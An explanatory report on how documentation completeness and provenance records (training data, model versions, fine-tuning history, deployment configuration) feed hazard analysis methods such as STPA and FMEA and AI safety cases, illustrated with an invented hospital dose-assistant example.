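# Documentation Completeness and Provenance Records in Hazard Assessment of AI Systems

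## What a safety review needs to know about an AI system

A safety review examines whether an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. Whether the system's developer or an outsider carries it out, the review depends on records of the data that went into the system, the version now running, any later training, and how the operator has set it up. With ordinary software, a reviewer can also read the source code, which spells out what the program does. This mostly doesn't work for machine learning because, as Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. To find out what it learned, a reviewer can test the model or look into its history.

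Documentation completeness measures what share of the information reviewers need has been written down, whether or not it is correct. A provenance record states where a model or dataset came from and lists, in order, what people did to it.

### Weights and what surrounds them

Current AI models consist mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network, which an algorithm adjusts when the model makes mistakes in training. Developers save the weights from time to time, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. The first training run uses a very large body of data, takes weeks or months, and produces a base model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data, for instance on X-ray images to make a general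 model better at reading them. In provenance records, "base model" is a relative term, because if one firm fine-tunes a model that another firm has already fine-tuned, the earlier model is the base of the later one.

Few people use a model's weights on their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI system as a setup that combines one or more models with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

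The deployment configuration is everything around the weights that shapes the system's behaviour in use. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions the operator places before each conversation), the tools the model can call, the permissions on those tools, input and output filters, the sampling settings that control how random the output is, and network access. It often also includes scaffolding, which the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines as extra software that leaves the model itself unchanged. A chatbot can therefore gain the ability to send email without any change to its weights.

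A product's name does not identify a fixed set of weights or a single AI system, because weights and configuration can change under the same name and one product can contain several systems. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers keep fine-tuning models after release and connect them to databases of recent facts. On its page for the *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, Meta explains that several models work together to rank posts, and that the models and their input signals change frequently. The page does not cover suggested posts or advertisements, which appear in the same feed but come from other systems.

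Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from training done after the base model is built and from extra computation when the system is used, and less from model size alone. If so, a record that covers only the original training run leaves out a growing part of what makes current systems capable.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers separate the harm they want to prevent from the condition that makes it possible. The *STPA Handbook*, the manual for a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. A loss, more commonly called a harm in AI, involves something people value, such as a life, a building, or the secrecy of sensitive information. In the handbook's example of a nuclear plant,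 the hazard is a release of radioactive material. The plant's engineers can control the release, but whether it kills anyone depends on the wind and how near the town is, which they can't control.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, while engineers define it as a dangerous state of the system. The engineers' definition is more useful in a review because a reviewer can look for a dangerous state before any event has happened. Suppose an office assistant can read confidential files and send messages to any outside address. The hazard is that confidential material can leave the company through the assistant, and it exists even when nothing leaks. A bad batch of fine-tuning data that makes the assistant careless with names would be a cause of the hazard, not the hazard itself. Records matter for both, because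 the configuration shows whether the system can enter the dangerous state and the training history may show why it would.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so assessing it requires numbers, or at least rankings. Khlaaf gives the example of a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others. She rates the severity as critical and the likelihood as between one in a thousand and one in ten. She also calls estimating such probabilities for AI systems an open problem, so a reviewer can often describe a hazard precisely long before anyone can defend a figure for its likelihood.

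The definition of a safety review includes a "stated use" because a system's safety depends on how and where it is used. Khlaaf borrows the idea of an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work, from self-driving cars. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow. Aviation authorities likewise approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and they have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have lacked such a boundary and that the number of possible applications makes their overall risk intractable to evaluate. She proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

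### Who reviews, and for what decision

A developer reviews its own system to decide whether to release it and with which safeguards. A deployer, which uses a model built by another organisation, decides whether to adopt it and for which tasks. Outside evaluators, such as a specialist testing firm or a government institute, usually report their findings to the developer, a government or the public rather than making decisions themselves. A regulator can keep a system off the market or order changes where the law allows. Each organisation typically divides the work internally, and Khlaaf lists policy, safety, security, engineering and law among the backgrounds involved.

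These reviewers have very different levels of access to information about a system. Bengio and colleagues find that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are built, safeguarded, tested and deployed, and least about systems that companies use only internally. Even a deployer with a contract may have access to little more than an interface.

The records a safety review needs can be spread across several organizations. In a hypothetical case, a software firm fine-tunes a large AI developer's model to draft discharge letters and sells the resulting assistant to a hospital, whose technicians connect it to patient files. The developer knows what the original training data was, the firm knows what it added, and the technicians know what the assistant can open, so a review at the hospital needs information from all three.

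### Four kinds of record

The hospital's reviewer needs to know whether the training data resembles the cases the system will meet. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) observe in *Datasheets for Datasets* that a model is unlikely to perform well when the setting where it is used doesn't match its training data. A model trained on letters about adults may do badly on a children's ward. The record should therefore cover where the data came from, how people collected and filtered it, and whom or what it leaves out.

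A safety review needs to know whether the model that is running is the same one that somebody tested. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, ask developers to state the model's version and how it differs from earlier ones, so that users can match known bugs to the right version. The hospital needs an identifier that points to one checkpoint, not just a product name.

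A fine-tuning history records the base model and every later round of training, with the data used in each. The reviewer uses it to check whether anyone has trained the model further since the tests, and on what data. According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from the output of stronger ones. A file of that size is easy to leave out of a record, and the computing bill for using it may be too low to notice.

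The deployment configuration should show what the system can read, do and reach, which can differ greatly between systems that use the same weights. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of models that predict what an image contains. One part of the company may use such a model to flag harmful content, and another may use it to recommend posts. A mistake in flagging may remove someone's photograph or leave up one that should have been removed, while a mistake in recommending shows someone an uninteresting picture.

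The categories partly overlap. Fine-tuning data is also training data, and every round of fine-tuning makes a new version. Keeping separate records still helps because different people usually hold them, and the records tend to have gaps where one organisation hands the system to the next.

### Where AI documentation came from

The documents that now carry this information began as a response to biased systems. In March 2018, Gebru and colleagues circulated the first draft of a proposal to give every dataset a datasheet, like those that list each electronic component's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They pointed to a test of three commercial programs that classified faces by gender, which were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on darker-skinned women up to 33% of the time. That October, Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru, proposed the model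 card, a one- or two-page document on a trained model's purpose, data, test results and limits, with the results broken down by groups of people. They presented it at a conference in January 2019, and model-sharing sites later adopted it. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) describes it as the primary framework through which developers inform users, many of whom are themselves developers building the model into other products.

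A document about one model leaves out the rest of the system. In 2018, researchers at IBM proposed fact sheets for whole AI services. In February 2022, Meta published a pilot "system card" for Instagram's feed ranking, reasoning that a model behaves differently depending on the system around it. Meta later released 22 such cards for Facebook and Instagram. Developers of large language models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now use the term "system card" for a longer report on a released system that covers its safety tests and safeguards. The original model card template predates general-purpose AI and, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out, has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations or risk assessments.

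### Four ways a record fails

*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study of ordinary software that groups faults in the content of documentation under completeness, up-to-dateness and correctness. AI also makes it common for a record to be impossible to check.

Even a careful document can have gaps that are easy to miss. One of the two sample model cards that Mitchell and colleagues published describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. According to the card, the developers first trained the network to recognise faces and then fine-tuned it on smiles. The card names the dataset of celebrity photographs used for smile detection, but not the face-recognition model or the data used to train it. A reviewer worried about which faces the network first learned from couldn't find out from the card. Such gaps also affect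 people who work on these systems. Bhat and colleagues report from interviews with practitioners that missing model documentation leads to hidden assumptions and the loss of knowledge about key decisions.

The other sample card covers a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, and Mitchell and colleagues used it to show how a record goes out of date. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" or "lesbian". By version 5 the developers had made performance much more even across such terms. An accurate card for version 1, if never revised, would have been wrong about the later classifier of the same name. Meta has suggested time stamps as a partial remedy for its own cards. From a time stamp, a reader can learn how old the card is, but not whether the system has changed since.

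That toxicity card also contains a record that outsiders cannot check. Its training data entry begins with the word "proprietary" and then mentions comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, which paid or volunteer raters had labelled. The description may be accurate, but an outsider cannot verify it without the comments. More detail would not by itself fix this, and Gebru and colleagues state explicitly that a datasheet is not meant to prove what a dataset contains or to track provenance or versions.

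False records are the hardest to notice because they look like accurate ones. Suppose the hospital's form for suppliers has twenty questions. The software firm answers all twenty, and under "version" it names the checkpoint that passed its safety tests. Because of a mix-up on the day of installation, however, the hospital has been running a different checkpoint from the start. The form still scores 100% for completeness. A rival firm that is unsure of its version number leaves that line blank, answers the other nineteen questions correctly, and scores 95%. The hospital calls the rival about the blank, but nothing on the first firm's form gives it a reason to call.

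Publication doesn't filter out such errors. When Bhat and colleagues studied Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, it put the heading "Model Card" on whatever description a developer uploaded and did not check the content. Mitchell and colleagues had already written that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators, and that standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading results, intentional or not, in the near term. They said outside audits and adversarial testing should accompany the cards.

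The *STPA Handbook* calls a decision-maker's beliefs about the thing under control a process model. A pilot who believes the aircraft is descending when it is climbing can follow every procedure correctly and still take a dangerous action. The hospital with the complete form is in the same position when it gives the assistant access to more patient files because the tests went well.

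## How hazard analysis turns records into findings

The process model is one element of hazard analysis, a structured procedure for finding hazards and their causes before they do harm. An analyst starts with information about the system, much of it in records, and produces a list of ways the system could hurt someone, each with its causes and usually a safeguard. Researchers have applied two such procedures from older branches of engineering to AI. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for inadequate control across a whole system, while Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) lists how each part can fail and ranks the failures by score. When a record is missing, the analyst misses some causes in an STPA and has no basis for some scores in an FMEA.

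The largest AI developers may not use either method. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, looked at the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. As of September 2025, the frameworks mentioned workshops, exercises with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic method for identifying hazards. The companies may do more internally than they publish.

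### STPA step by step

STPA grew out of an accident model that Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, proposed in the early 2000s. Older methods assumed that accidents start when something breaks. Leveson argued that a system can also do harm while every part works as designed, because the parts interact in ways that nobody controls. The handbook gives an example from Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The motion of the ferries triggered the device in parked cars, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks could clear them.

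The analyst first lists losses, then the hazards that could lead to them. The handbook advises stopping at about seven to ten hazards and describing them without the word "unsafe", because it hides the condition that the analyst has to name. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft fly closer together than the minimum separation, the constraint is that they must keep at least that separation. A further constraint covers what must happen if they don't.

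Some constraints on AI systems depend directly on records. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which notes that STPA has only recently been applied to the most capable AI models, includes a constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities. A second constraint requires the system to detect any mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Checking these constraints requires knowing which model is running and what it can do.

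Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. Commands, which STPA calls control actions, run down the diagram, and feedback runs up. The arrows show where information can pass, not physical connections. They don't imply that anyone will obey a command or that the feedback will be accurate.

The handbook starts from a controller's responsibilities and works out what feedback it needs to meet them. An airliner's brake computer has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect one. The same reasoning applies to provenance records, which are a form of feedback in STPA's terms. If a hospital committee has to withdraw an AI assistant whenever the model changes, it needs to hear about each change from whoever made it.

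The analyst then looks for situations in which each control action would be dangerous. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a slide presentation, lists four patterns: a controller fails to give a command that safety requires, gives an unsafe command, gives a safe command too early or too late, or stops a command too soon or continues it too long. In a worked example published by IPA, Japan's information-technology promotion agency, a computer opens a catalyst valve while the water valve is not open. Opening the catalyst valve is a normal command, but the position of the water valve makes it an unsafe control action in this case.

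In the last step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would take the unsafe action or why a safe command might have no effect. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, acknowledges that newcomers may get stuck at this step and proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check whether a set is complete and find the gaps. The structure can reveal that a kind of scenario is missing, but the analyst still needs facts about the system to write it.

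### False beliefs as a cause of accidents

The crash of the Mars Polar Lander, which the handbook describes, shows how a controller's false process model can lead to an accident. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. Sensors on the legs signalled touchdown, but unfolding the legs in the air also set them off, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) lays out the crash as a chain that runs from false feedback (a touchdown signal in the air) to a false process model (the spacecraft is on the ground), an unsafe control action (disable the thrusters) and a loss.

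The crash was also a documentation failure. According to the handbook, the false signals were expected, but the software requirements left them out, possibly because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage of the descent. Its engineers had decided to start it early to even out the processor's load.

People make the same kind of mistake. When a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a Moscow crosswind in 2012, its sensors did not register the weight on the wheels, so the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would work as usual and raised engine power to stop faster. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

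Missing feedback can mislead a controller as badly as false feedback. At the University of Graz, pilots in a flight simulator kept breaking pedals that hold up well in the real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so the pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The handbook recommends giving the pilots the missing feedback rather than buying stronger pedals or retraining them.

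*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* states that accidents often occur when the process model is incorrect. The handbook's cases show how this happens but not how often, because they were chosen to illustrate the method. The IPA material describes a faulty process model as inconsistent, incomplete or incorrect. A safety reviewer can form any of these from documents that contradict each other, leave something out or are wrong.

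### Fitting STPA to AI

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three machine learning systems and used the experience to develop a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). One system, under development in the Netherlands, uses linear regression to warn of sepsis in premature babies before doctors suspect it. Another, in Canada, uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to set insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human approving each dose. The third case covered text-to-image tools that artists use to make storyboards for videos.

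Much of the information came from talking to people. For the sepsis model, the lead author relied mainly on a published paper but also met the developer and a data scientist. For the insulin system, she met monthly with two researchers, and for the image tools, she ran eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. An outside reviewer with only a model card would start with much less information.

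The four steps carried over to AI with a few changes. Engineers usually agree on what counts as a loss when an aircraft crashes, but there is no such agreement about AI. The sepsis analysis therefore covered patient privacy and the physician's reputation as well as injury to the baby, and the storyboard analysis covered lost creativity and diversity. Rismani and colleagues recommend identifying losses through published lists of AI harms, regulations for the relevant industry, and research with affected communities.

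Drawing the system boundary was harder. In STPA, the boundary contains whatever designers can control, which in machine learning excludes what the model learns. Rismani and colleagues therefore drew three boundaries for each of their three cases, around activities such as data collection, model development and use, and made a control diagram for each of the nine boundaries.

They sorted the unsafe control actions into malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication. The sepsis project's data team would make a poor design decision if it chose input variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The model would then learn from the suspicion it is supposed to anticipate. A good test score would not expose the mistake and might even result from it, but a reviewer could spot it in a record of the variables and how the hospital collected them.

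A common loss scenario across the cases was a missing feedback loop between teams. Model developers often use a dataset that another group collected and processed at a different time, with no channel for communication between the two groups. Dataset documentation is one way to provide that channel.

Rismani and colleagues conclude that STPA's concepts apply readily to AI. The three cases support that, but they don't show that STPA finds more hazards than other methods, because the team didn't try another method on the same systems. The *STPA Handbook* claims that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all their scenarios and many more, but that claim comes from STPA's developers. None of the three systems was an AI agent. Four graduate students tested an early draft of the guideline. Rismani and colleagues also warn that a poorly conducted analysis can give outsiders a false sense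 of assurance.

### An invented example: the ward assistant

In this invented case, a hospital wants an assistant that answers nurses' questions about drug doses. A supplier fine-tunes an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The hospital's computing team connects the model to a drug database and writes a system prompt instructing it to look up every dose there and to give none if the database has no entry. A medicines committee decides which wards may use the assistant.

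The loss that matters most to the committee is a patient's death or injury. The hazard is that the assistant offers a nurse a dose outside the safe range for that patient, and the constraint is that every dose it offers must be within that range.

In the control structure, the supplier controls the weights, the computing team controls the prompt and the database connection, and the committee controls where the assistant runs. The assistant influences the nurses by showing them doses. For feedback, nurses report errors, the database logs each lookup, and the supplier is supposed to tell the committee about every round of training.

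Showing a dose can be unsafe in all four of STPA's patterns. The assistant may show nothing in an emergency even though the database has an entry. It may show an adult dose for a child, or show a dose before anyone has entered the child's weight. It may also keep a dose on the screen after a kidney test shows that the dose is now dangerous. The committee can also act unsafely by letting the children's ward use a version that nobody has tested on children's doses.

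With full records, the committee can read how the supplier fine-tuned the model. The supplier first used 30,000 questions and answers from adult wards, and the hospital ran its safety tests on the result. Nurses then complained that the answers were long and slow. The supplier responded with another round of training on 1,200 short answers, most of which stated a dose without a database lookup. The committee can now write all six of these loss scenarios:

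| Loss scenario | Record that supports it | Without the fine-tuning record |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives a child an adult dose because all its original fine-tuning examples came from adult wards | Source of the 30,000 examples | Lost |
| The assistant skips the database because the short answers trained it to reply directly | Content of the 1,200 examples | Lost |
| The committee opens a new ward on the strength of tests that predate the latest training | Date of each round and the checkpoint it produced | Lost |
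| The assistant shows an old dose because the database missed an update | Database version log | Can still be written |
| Someone shortens the system prompt and deletes the instruction to look up doses | Deployment configuration | Can still be written |
| A nurse reads a dose per kilogram as the total dose | Screen design and ward procedure | Can still be written |

Without the fine-tuning record, the committee can replace the lost scenarios only with something like "the assistant gives a wrong dose because of its training". That could happen with any model, and the hospital can't use it to decide what to test or change. With the specific scenarios, the hospital would have reason to keep the assistant off the children's ward, block any answer that comes without a lookup, and repeat the tests on the current checkpoint.

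An experienced analyst might guess that the training examples came from adult wards. The guess is worth writing down as a question for the supplier, but the committee can't tell how seriously to take it. The same ambiguity arises in a case that Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, describe, where standard detection programs recognise lighter-skinned pedestrians better than darker-skinned ones. Biased training data could be responsible, and so could a design decision such as the choice of error measure used in training. Error rates alone don't settle which it is. (Schnitzer and colleagues call such root causes "AI hazards", so biased data is a hazard in their framework and a cause of a hazard in STPA.)

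STPA can expose the gap because the handbook allows an analyst to begin with an incomplete control structure and use the analysis to find missing feedback. If the diagram includes the supplier, the committee will see that it receives no information about later training. It can then write a scenario in which the supplier changes the model without telling the committee, and refuse any release without a checkpoint identifier and a training history. If the analyst draws the boundary around the hospital and leaves out the supplier, nobody will notice that the feedback is missing.

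STPA would not expose a false record in the same way. If the supplier sends a training history that omits the 1,200 short answers, the feedback in the diagram appears complete, and the committee treats the old tests as current.

Some safeguards work without the record. The hospital could install a program that blocks any dose that doesn't match the database. That would catch many doses that the assistant supplies without a lookup, whatever made it skip the database. The program would not catch an adult dose given for a child if it accepts any dose the database lists for the drug.

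### FMEA and its scores

FMEA starts from the parts of a system instead of its losses. The analyst lists each component or step, the ways it can fail (its failure modes) and the effects of each failure, then scores each failure. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* uses the common scheme of three scores from 1 to 10. Severity covers the effect on patients, data and the system's performance. Occurrence estimates how often the failure happens in normal operation. Detection rates how hard the failure is to catch before it does harm. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

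One row for the ward assistant might have "states a dose without looking it up" as the failure mode and "patient receives an overdose" as the effect. Suppose the hospital has the fine-tuning record, has repeated its tests on the running checkpoint after the supplier corrected the training, and has found that the assistant now rarely skips the lookup. The record also shows which kinds of question to watch, and a pharmacist checks the answers to them. The team scores severity 9, occurrence 2 and detection 3, for a product of 54.

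Without the record, severity stays at 9, because an overdose does the same harm whatever its cause. The team no longer knows whether its tests covered the running checkpoint, so occurrence could be from 2 to 6. The pharmacist may be watching the wrong questions, so detection could be from 3 to 9. The product of the three scores ranges from 54 (9 × 2 × 3) to 486 (9 × 6 × 9).

A form with one box for each score hides that range. A team that has seen no failures may enter the low figures, and the row will show 54, just as it would if the hospital had the record. Many teams act only on the rows with the highest products, so a team with a strict cut-off might not act on a row at 54. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a paper on radiotherapy, reports that published analyses of radiosurgery list between 86 and 409 failure modes, and that teams' cut-offs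 for action vary from the top 5% to every row.

An unknown should therefore widen the range rather than default to a low score. The hospital should enter 54 to 486 and treat the row as unresolved. The more cautious option, giving every unknown the worst possible score, could push so many rows to the top that the ranking would be of little use. A range also shows how much finding out more could help. If either occurrence or detection were settled at its low value, the upper end would fall to 162. *Prioritization of Medical Errors in Patient Safety Management* offers some precedent, as it proposes a framework that rates errors with intervals.

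Multiplying FMEA scores is a problem even with a wider range, because the scores are ordinal. They put failures in order, but the steps between them have no fixed size. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. A minor failure with severity 3, occurrence 6 and detection 3 has a product of 54, the same as the rare overdose. The radiotherapy paper calls the risk priority number a recognised problem with FMEA. The hospital's range still runs from the lowest to the highest product its scores allow, but 486 does not mean nine times the risk of 54.

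FMEA also tends to miss harm that comes from interactions between parts, because it assumes that components behave the same alone as they do together. The handbook gives an aviation case in which this was false. A manufacturer had calculated that an aircraft battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A separate system was supposed to clear the smoke, but the battery malfunction had also shut down that system's power unit. On the hospital ward, the system prompt might specify brief answers while the database puts children's doses at the end of each entry. Each would pass its own row in the FMEA, but together they could cause the answer to leave out a child's dose.

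Khlaaf objects to taking FMEA out of its original setting, hardware safety, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning they follow from the design and recur until someone changes it. An occurrence score of 2 for a valve can rest on years of failure data, but the same score for an AI model may cover a failure that almost never happens on one ward and constantly on another. Khlaaf doesn't dismiss FMEA as a way to find defects in components, but she argues that it belongs inside a broader analysis of the system. Without that context, she warns, borrowed safety terms can give people a false sense of safety.

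Incident reports could give the occurrence score some basis. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) tested two hospital teams' FMEAs of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, in part by comparing the findings with the hospital's database of reported incidents. The ward assistant's hospital could make the same comparison only if each incident report identified the checkpoint that was running. Otherwise it would mix the failures of different models that share one product name.

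### When AI drafts the analysis

Safety engineers now use language models to draft hazard analyses, so a reviewer may also need to know how an analysis was produced. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, points out that two FMEA tables can look identical but deserve different amounts of trust, depending on how they were produced. Engineers may have thought through the failures themselves and used AI only to format the table, or they may have accepted the failures AI proposed without searching for more.

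Siddique's concern is that an AI draft narrows what its human reviewers go on to consider. They adopt its categories, spend most of their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard that they find and it did not. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also cut the time for review. He builds a mathematical model of these effects. If the AI finds a share *a* of all the safety issues and an engineer working alone would find a share *h*, the expected share found when one engineer reviews an AI draft is

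*Q = a + (1 − a) × r × t × h*

where *r* is the fraction of the engineer's ability that survives seeing the draft, and *t* is the fraction that survives the shorter schedule. Siddique sets *a* at 0.65, *h* at 0.85 and *t* at 0.6. He gets *r* by multiplying 0.8 for the borrowed categories, 0.3 for the time left to explore and 0.7 for the self-doubt, which makes 0.168. The result is 68%, well below the 85% that the engineer would have found alone.

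The formula is a theorem, so it holds if its assumptions do. It assumes that the reviewer keeps every correct entry in the draft, and that an issue the AI missed is no harder than average for a human to find. The second assumption is doubtful, since some issues are hard for everyone. Siddique states that the input values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, so the 68% is an example of what the model can produce, not an observed loss of quality.

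Some of his comparisons also need care. He reports 88% when people and AI work separately and then combine their results, but that figure uses three human analysts, while the 68% uses one reviewer. With one analyst, the same formula gives about 84%, slightly below the engineer working alone. He also says that an AI draft does no harm in his example if the AI can find at least 74% of the issues, but his formula gives a threshold of about 84%. There is a stronger case for having the engineer work first and the AI then look for gaps. The model gives 90% for that arrangement with a single engineer, though it assumes that none of the engineer's original findings are lost.

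The data in the paper come from other researchers' studies. In 2023, Diemert and Weber found that 64% of a language model's responses in a hazard analysis contained useful information. In 2024, Charalampidou and colleagues found that about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA needed expert correction. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The models in these studies are now old, and the consultants were not safety engineers. The results make Siddique's concern plausible but don't show how much an AI draft affects a hazard analysis today.

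His practical advice doesn't depend on the numbers. He suggests that an assessor ask how people and AI divided the work on each part of the analysis. If the AI went first, the assessor should ask for evidence that it is good enough at comparable tasks and find out how many of the listed failures came from the AI with only light editing. Answering these questions requires a provenance record of the analysis.

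In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) designed such a record by running STPA on their own AI-assisted STPA tool. The hazards they found included unlogged model calls, results attributed to different model versions without anyone noticing, and reports emailed with unresolved errors. The tool now writes a manifest for every run, listing the model, its settings, and hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file) of the system description and the tool's standing instructions. A separate log records each call to the model.

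Their tests suggest why the record should name the model. They wrote 29 safety principles for such tools and checked how many appeared when the tool analysed its own design. A pair of strong models produced 26 of the 29, and a weaker pair produced 15. A program counted the principles by searching for wording, so the count measures whether a topic appears, not how well the analysis handles it. An apparent jump to 100% coverage in an earlier result disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings.

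By default, the log keeps hashes of the prompts and answers instead of the text. An auditor can use them to confirm that a prompt someone hands over is the one the tool used, but can't use them to reconstruct a lost prompt. The hash of the system description reveals a change to the system only if someone updates the description. If the ward assistant's supplier reports another round of training and the hospital updates its description, the hash will no longer match, and a reviewer can see that the old analysis covered an earlier version. If the supplier never mentions the training, the hash will still match, and the reviewer can't tell from the hash that the system has changed.

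## How the evidence in a safety case goes out of date

The hash in Tetteh and colleagues' tool links one hazard analysis to one description of a system. Test results need the same kind of link, because people keep citing them after the system has changed. Developers and deployers usually cite them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt safety cases, in 1965, and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

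### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is a test result or other artefact that establishes facts, and the argument explains why those facts support the claim. The context states the conditions the claim covers, such as the users, setting and version.

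The hospital with the ward assistant might claim that the assistant skips the drug database on fewer than 1 in 100 dose questions. Its evidence is a test in which the assistant answered 299 questions and looked up every dose. The argument is that the test questions are a fair sample of what nurses ask, so the result is evidence about the ward. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*) at confidence *c*. With 299 trials and 95% confidence, the limit is just under 1%. The context limits the claim to adult wards and the tested configuration.

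The calculation is valid only if the same system gave all 299 answers and is now in use on the ward. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) includes caching (reusing stored results) and routing (choosing which model handles a request) in the configuration that a test covers, along with the weights, prompts and filters. It cites Chen and colleagues, who found that behaviour differed substantially between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

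Older industries could mostly avoid outdated safety evidence. Lee and colleagues point out that aircraft software stays frozen after certification, so its safety case holds until the next design change. AI systems keep changing after release, and each change can leave the evidence describing an earlier version of the system.

### A check for stale evidence

Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed that software should look for this separation automatically. Each item of evidence carries a manifest, a list of the inputs that produced it and their versions:

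*m* = {(*a*₁, *v*₁), ..., (*a*ₙ, *v*ₙ)}

Here *a*₁ is an input and *v*₁ is its version when somebody produced the evidence. The software flags the evidence if any input on the list now has a version later than the one recorded. For the 299-question test, the comparison looks like this:

| Input | Version in the manifest | Version now running | Later version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4 | 4 | No |
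| System prompt | 12 | 15 | Yes |
| Tool list | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Filter | 2 | 2 | No |

The software flags the test because there are two later versions, though one would be enough. It doesn't flag everything else in the safety case. Suppose the filter blocks doses that don't match the database, and technicians have tested it separately by feeding it wrong doses. That test's manifest lists only filter 2, so its result still counts as current.

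Jaradat and Graydon give the example of a system that estimates how much fuel is left in a heavy road vehicle, because running out can disable the steering and brakes. Engineers had analysed the design of the system's program to show that it could not get stuck in an endless loop. If somebody later merged two of the program's parts, the manifest would show that the analysis covered an older design. The claims in a safety case carry version numbers too, so the safety-case software could highlight a claim about a part that no longer exists.

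Evidence can also go out of date when something it depends on indirectly changes. The hospital's FMEA gives skipped lookups a low occurrence score because of the 299-question test. If the FMEA's manifest lists the test but not the system prompt, the software can't flag the score directly when the prompt changes. It has to trace the dependency from the FMEA to the test and from the test to the prompt, which it can do only if every item along the way has its own manifest.

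Programmers have long used the same idea to decide which parts of a program to rebuild after an edit. Jaradat and Graydon applied it to safety arguments but had not yet built or tested their version. Their rule checks only for later versions, so for a deployed system it needs a small correction, which is to check for any difference in version. Otherwise, if the hospital went back to filter 1 after a fault, the evidence from filter 2 would pass the check even though it described a different program.

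### Changes that nobody recorded

Like the hash of a system description, the check can't detect a change that nobody recorded. If the supplier retrains the model but keeps the old label, the hospital's record and the manifest both show weights 4, so the evidence passes.

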